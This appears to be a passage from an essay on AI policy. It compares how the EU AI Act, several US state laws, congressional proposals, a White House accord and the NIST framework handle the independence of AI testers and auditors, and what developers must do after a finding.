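A bank can protect its own money by insisting on a test before it connects the refund agent, and legislators can also protect people who lack that bargaining power. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and six large companies have signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. The laws and the agreement differ in how independent a tester must be and in what must happen after a finding.

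Most AI laws and voluntary agreements apply to companies that train very large models. They would cover the supplier of the model behind the refund agent, but usually not the retailer.

### Adversarial testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires adversarial testing, unlike the US state laws. Article 55 covers general-purpose models capable enough to pose risks across the EU, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers who neglect them since August 2, 2026.

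Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify who must do the testing. An introductory passage of the Act mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a developer's own red team can do it, no matter whom its members report to.

Under Article 55, developers must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the authorities, together with possible corrective measures. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the article does not require a retest by anyone outside the company.

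Separate rules cover *high-risk systems*, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider may check its own system against the requirements. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately take corrective action, which can mean fixing, withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

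Under the Act, "corrective action" may therefore mean only fixing a failure without addressing its cause, because the duty to look for causes begins at a higher threshold. Criterion XVI of the US nuclear rules makes a similar distinction. Article 20 still gives a red team's written findings some legal weight, because a provider that has received a well-documented report of a failure would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect one.

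EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply that August. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas, which do not cover refund agents, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

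The code goes further than the Act on independence. Under Appendix 3.5, which Charnock and colleagues quote, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

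Both exceptions are reasonable, but developers have a lot of control over whether they apply. The developer itself compares the new model with the old one. It also decides what to offer evaluators, and an offer of three days' access on poor terms might attract no qualified applicants. A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the model's risks are acceptable.

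If the risks are not acceptable, a signatory must hold back or restrict the model, or strengthen its protections, and then assess the risks again. This is closer to a compulsory retest than anything in Article 55. However, the signatory decides which risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote.

### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, was signed in July 2026. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

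Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The report must disclose who took part and any conflicts of interest.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor and may replace it the following year, which gives the auditor a reason to write a lenient report. The act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and it sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with that client.

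The access rules are stronger, entitling auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. However, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their note-taking.

The audit checks whether the company has met the act's requirements for its *frontier AI framework*, the published document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The audit does not have to establish whether a model is safe or include any adversarial testing. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the description can be vague. Charnock and colleagues quote the frameworks of OpenAI, which promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic, which promises it "as appropriate". An auditor could seldom prove that a company had broken such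 a promise, so a developer could receive an entirely favourable audit for a model that no outsider had tested.

If the auditor finds a material deviation, the report must describe and explain it and include any recommendations. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer does not have to carry out the recommendations or reply to them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. However, the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

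An unfavourable audit can still have consequences, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. The attorney general could use the audit to decide whom to sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for the companies the act covers, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue.

A developer can also end a deviation from its framework by changing the framework. Suppose a company has promised to let an outside red team attack every major model before release, and the auditor discovers that it skipped a test. The company could hold the next test on time, or it could delete the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not forbid the deletion, though critics would be able to see it, which might embarrass the company.

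The act comes closest to a duty to respond in its rules for employees. Developers must give staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a substantial danger. They must send the person who reported it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors must see these reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. Members of an in-house red team could use this channel and would receive a response, which the aviation testers of the 1990s did not.

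Few red-team findings would qualify, though, because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An employee can also report a violation of the act itself, such as a company's failure to run a test it committed to in its framework.

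### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws impose much the same duties on large developers as the Illinois act but do not require an audit. The law firm Akerman observes that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The disclosure helps customers compare developers, but the requirement sets no minimum standard of independence.

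These laws also mostly let the developer decide how to respond to a finding. California can fine a company up to $1 million for not following its own framework. New York's maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to DLA Piper. However, New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections that Illinois copied from California.

### Qualifications for auditors in California

California passed two further laws in September 2026 that regulate the testers instead of the developers. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official status for *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. A state agency must publish the criteria for this status by January 1, 2028.

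The agency must at least consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of their control. The organisation may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing organisations, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. California can therefore act against a compromised tester without waiting for a developer to dismiss it.

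The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while taking part in its audit. An earlier version of the bill would have added a 12-month cooling-off period after the audit.

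Neither law requires developers to order an audit, and SB 813 explicitly rules out that interpretation. SB 813 also doesn't require any particular response to an audit's results. It does give companies one reason to volunteer for an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, proof that an audit met a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

### Proposals in Congress

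There is no comparable federal law. Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals that would make audits by licensed organisations a national requirement. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license organisations to audit the most capable models twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and protect auditors from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection could help honest auditors resist pressure from an angry developer, but it would also remove a penalty for careless work.

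The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would also require organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess developers every six months. These organisations would verify that developers were reducing catastrophic risks, which is closer to checking whether problems have been fixed than to auditing whether a company follows its own document.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or biological weapon that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a finding would lead to government action, but many of the serious flaws testers found would fall below the threshold.

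### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

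The two-page accord asks for four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it reveals. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the problems are fixed.

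On paper, this arrangement handles repairs better than the one in Illinois because it makes two named groups responsible for them, one of which sits above management. It also gives outside findings a route to the board, which many in-house red teams lack.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

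The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31, let the auditor begin in the summer, and still have met its commitment. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, since the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due. When the board committees first meet, they may have little more than management's account to review. Later meetings could be more useful, but the published deadlines do not cover them.

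Each company will also hire its own auditor. The accord calls for the auditor to be independent, but a signatory that picked a lenient firm would face no legal penalty.

### NIST's framework for any organisation

The retailer could use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023 for organisations of any kind. Under the framework, regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A colleague from another team would be enough, even one who shared a manager with the developers. That colleague would have some of what IEEE calls technical independence but no managerial or financial independence.

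The framework asks organisations to plan and document a response to each high-priority risk. They may reduce the risk, avoid it, transfer it (for example, to an insurer) or accept it, and they should document any risk that remains for users. They should also make someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in ways its designers did not intend. If the retailer followed this advice, it would have a written decision about the refund flaw, but nobody outside the company would check whether the decision was sensible or had been carried out.

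### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Legal force | How independent must the tester be? | What must follow from a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | The developer's own staff may test | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can order further measures |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider may check most listed uses itself | Immediate corrective action; an investigation of causes if people are at risk |
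| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Hold back, restrict or better protect the model if the risk is unacceptable, then reassess |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 2028 | An outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer | Publication within 30 days; no duty to adopt recommendations |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 2026 and 2027 | No minimum | The developer must follow its own framework |
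| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding on auditors who seek the status or sell covered audits | Free of the client's control, with no pay tied to results | Nothing specific |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An independent outside auditor that the company hires | The internal team and board committee should see that repairs take place |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | People who did not build the system | A documented response, which may be to accept the risk |

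### A market for testers without a duty to repair

On a favourable reading, these rules are building a market for independent testing, and that market has to come first. Illinois creates customers for audits, and California will give them a way to identify qualified auditors. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the Illinois act as part of a broader shift from relying on developers' own documents to verifying them. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

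It makes sense to regulate testers first, because a law that forced developers to obey auditors would be dangerous while the methods are unsettled and few auditors have a track record. A bad recommendation could make a model worse. Published reports may also lead developers to fix problems even when no law specifically requires them to. The Illinois act leaves duties under other laws intact, so a developer that ignored a clear written warning might later have to explain this in court.

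The market for AI audits is likely to be very small. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from every client, which exceeds even the 15% limit that Brundage and colleagues found in other fields. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the market is forming faster than anyone is designing the institutions around it. They also object that the rules concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few large models, while ordinary businesses need evidence about the products they use. For example, a retailer would learn almost nothing from a favourable audit of its AI supplier about whether a customer's email could trigger a refund.

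A more critical reading is that the rules require developers to have a tester but not to fix the problems the tester finds. This criticism fits the US state laws well. Illinois regulates who may audit, what the auditor may see and when the report must appear, but it doesn't require the developer to respond to the recommendations. The clearest American commitment to fixing problems is in the White House accord, which is unenforceable. The criticism is less fair to the EU, where developers have a legal duty to reduce the risks they find, although they can largely decide when they have done enough.

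The critical reading seems more accurate for the United States. The FAA and the Pentagon had plenty of capable testers, but the problems they found still went unfixed for years. More auditors would not by themselves prevent this at an AI company.

Legislators could narrow the gap without giving auditors control over products. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator who finds a serious deficiency should also specify what evidence would show that the developer has dealt with it. The developer would then fix the problem or explain why it disputes the finding, the evaluator would retest, and any unresolved issues would stay visible in the record. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish the recommendations they will adopt, along with a plan and regular progress reports.

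A small amendment could get Illinois part of the way there, since its audits are already annual. The state could require developers to answer each recommendation within, say, 60 days, and require the next auditor to report what the developer did about it. Developers might then press auditors to make fewer recommendations or word them vaguely, much as a veto can put pressure on a red team's severity ratings. They would have less reason to do so if the law required only an answer, because they could openly reject a recommendation they disagreed with and explain why.
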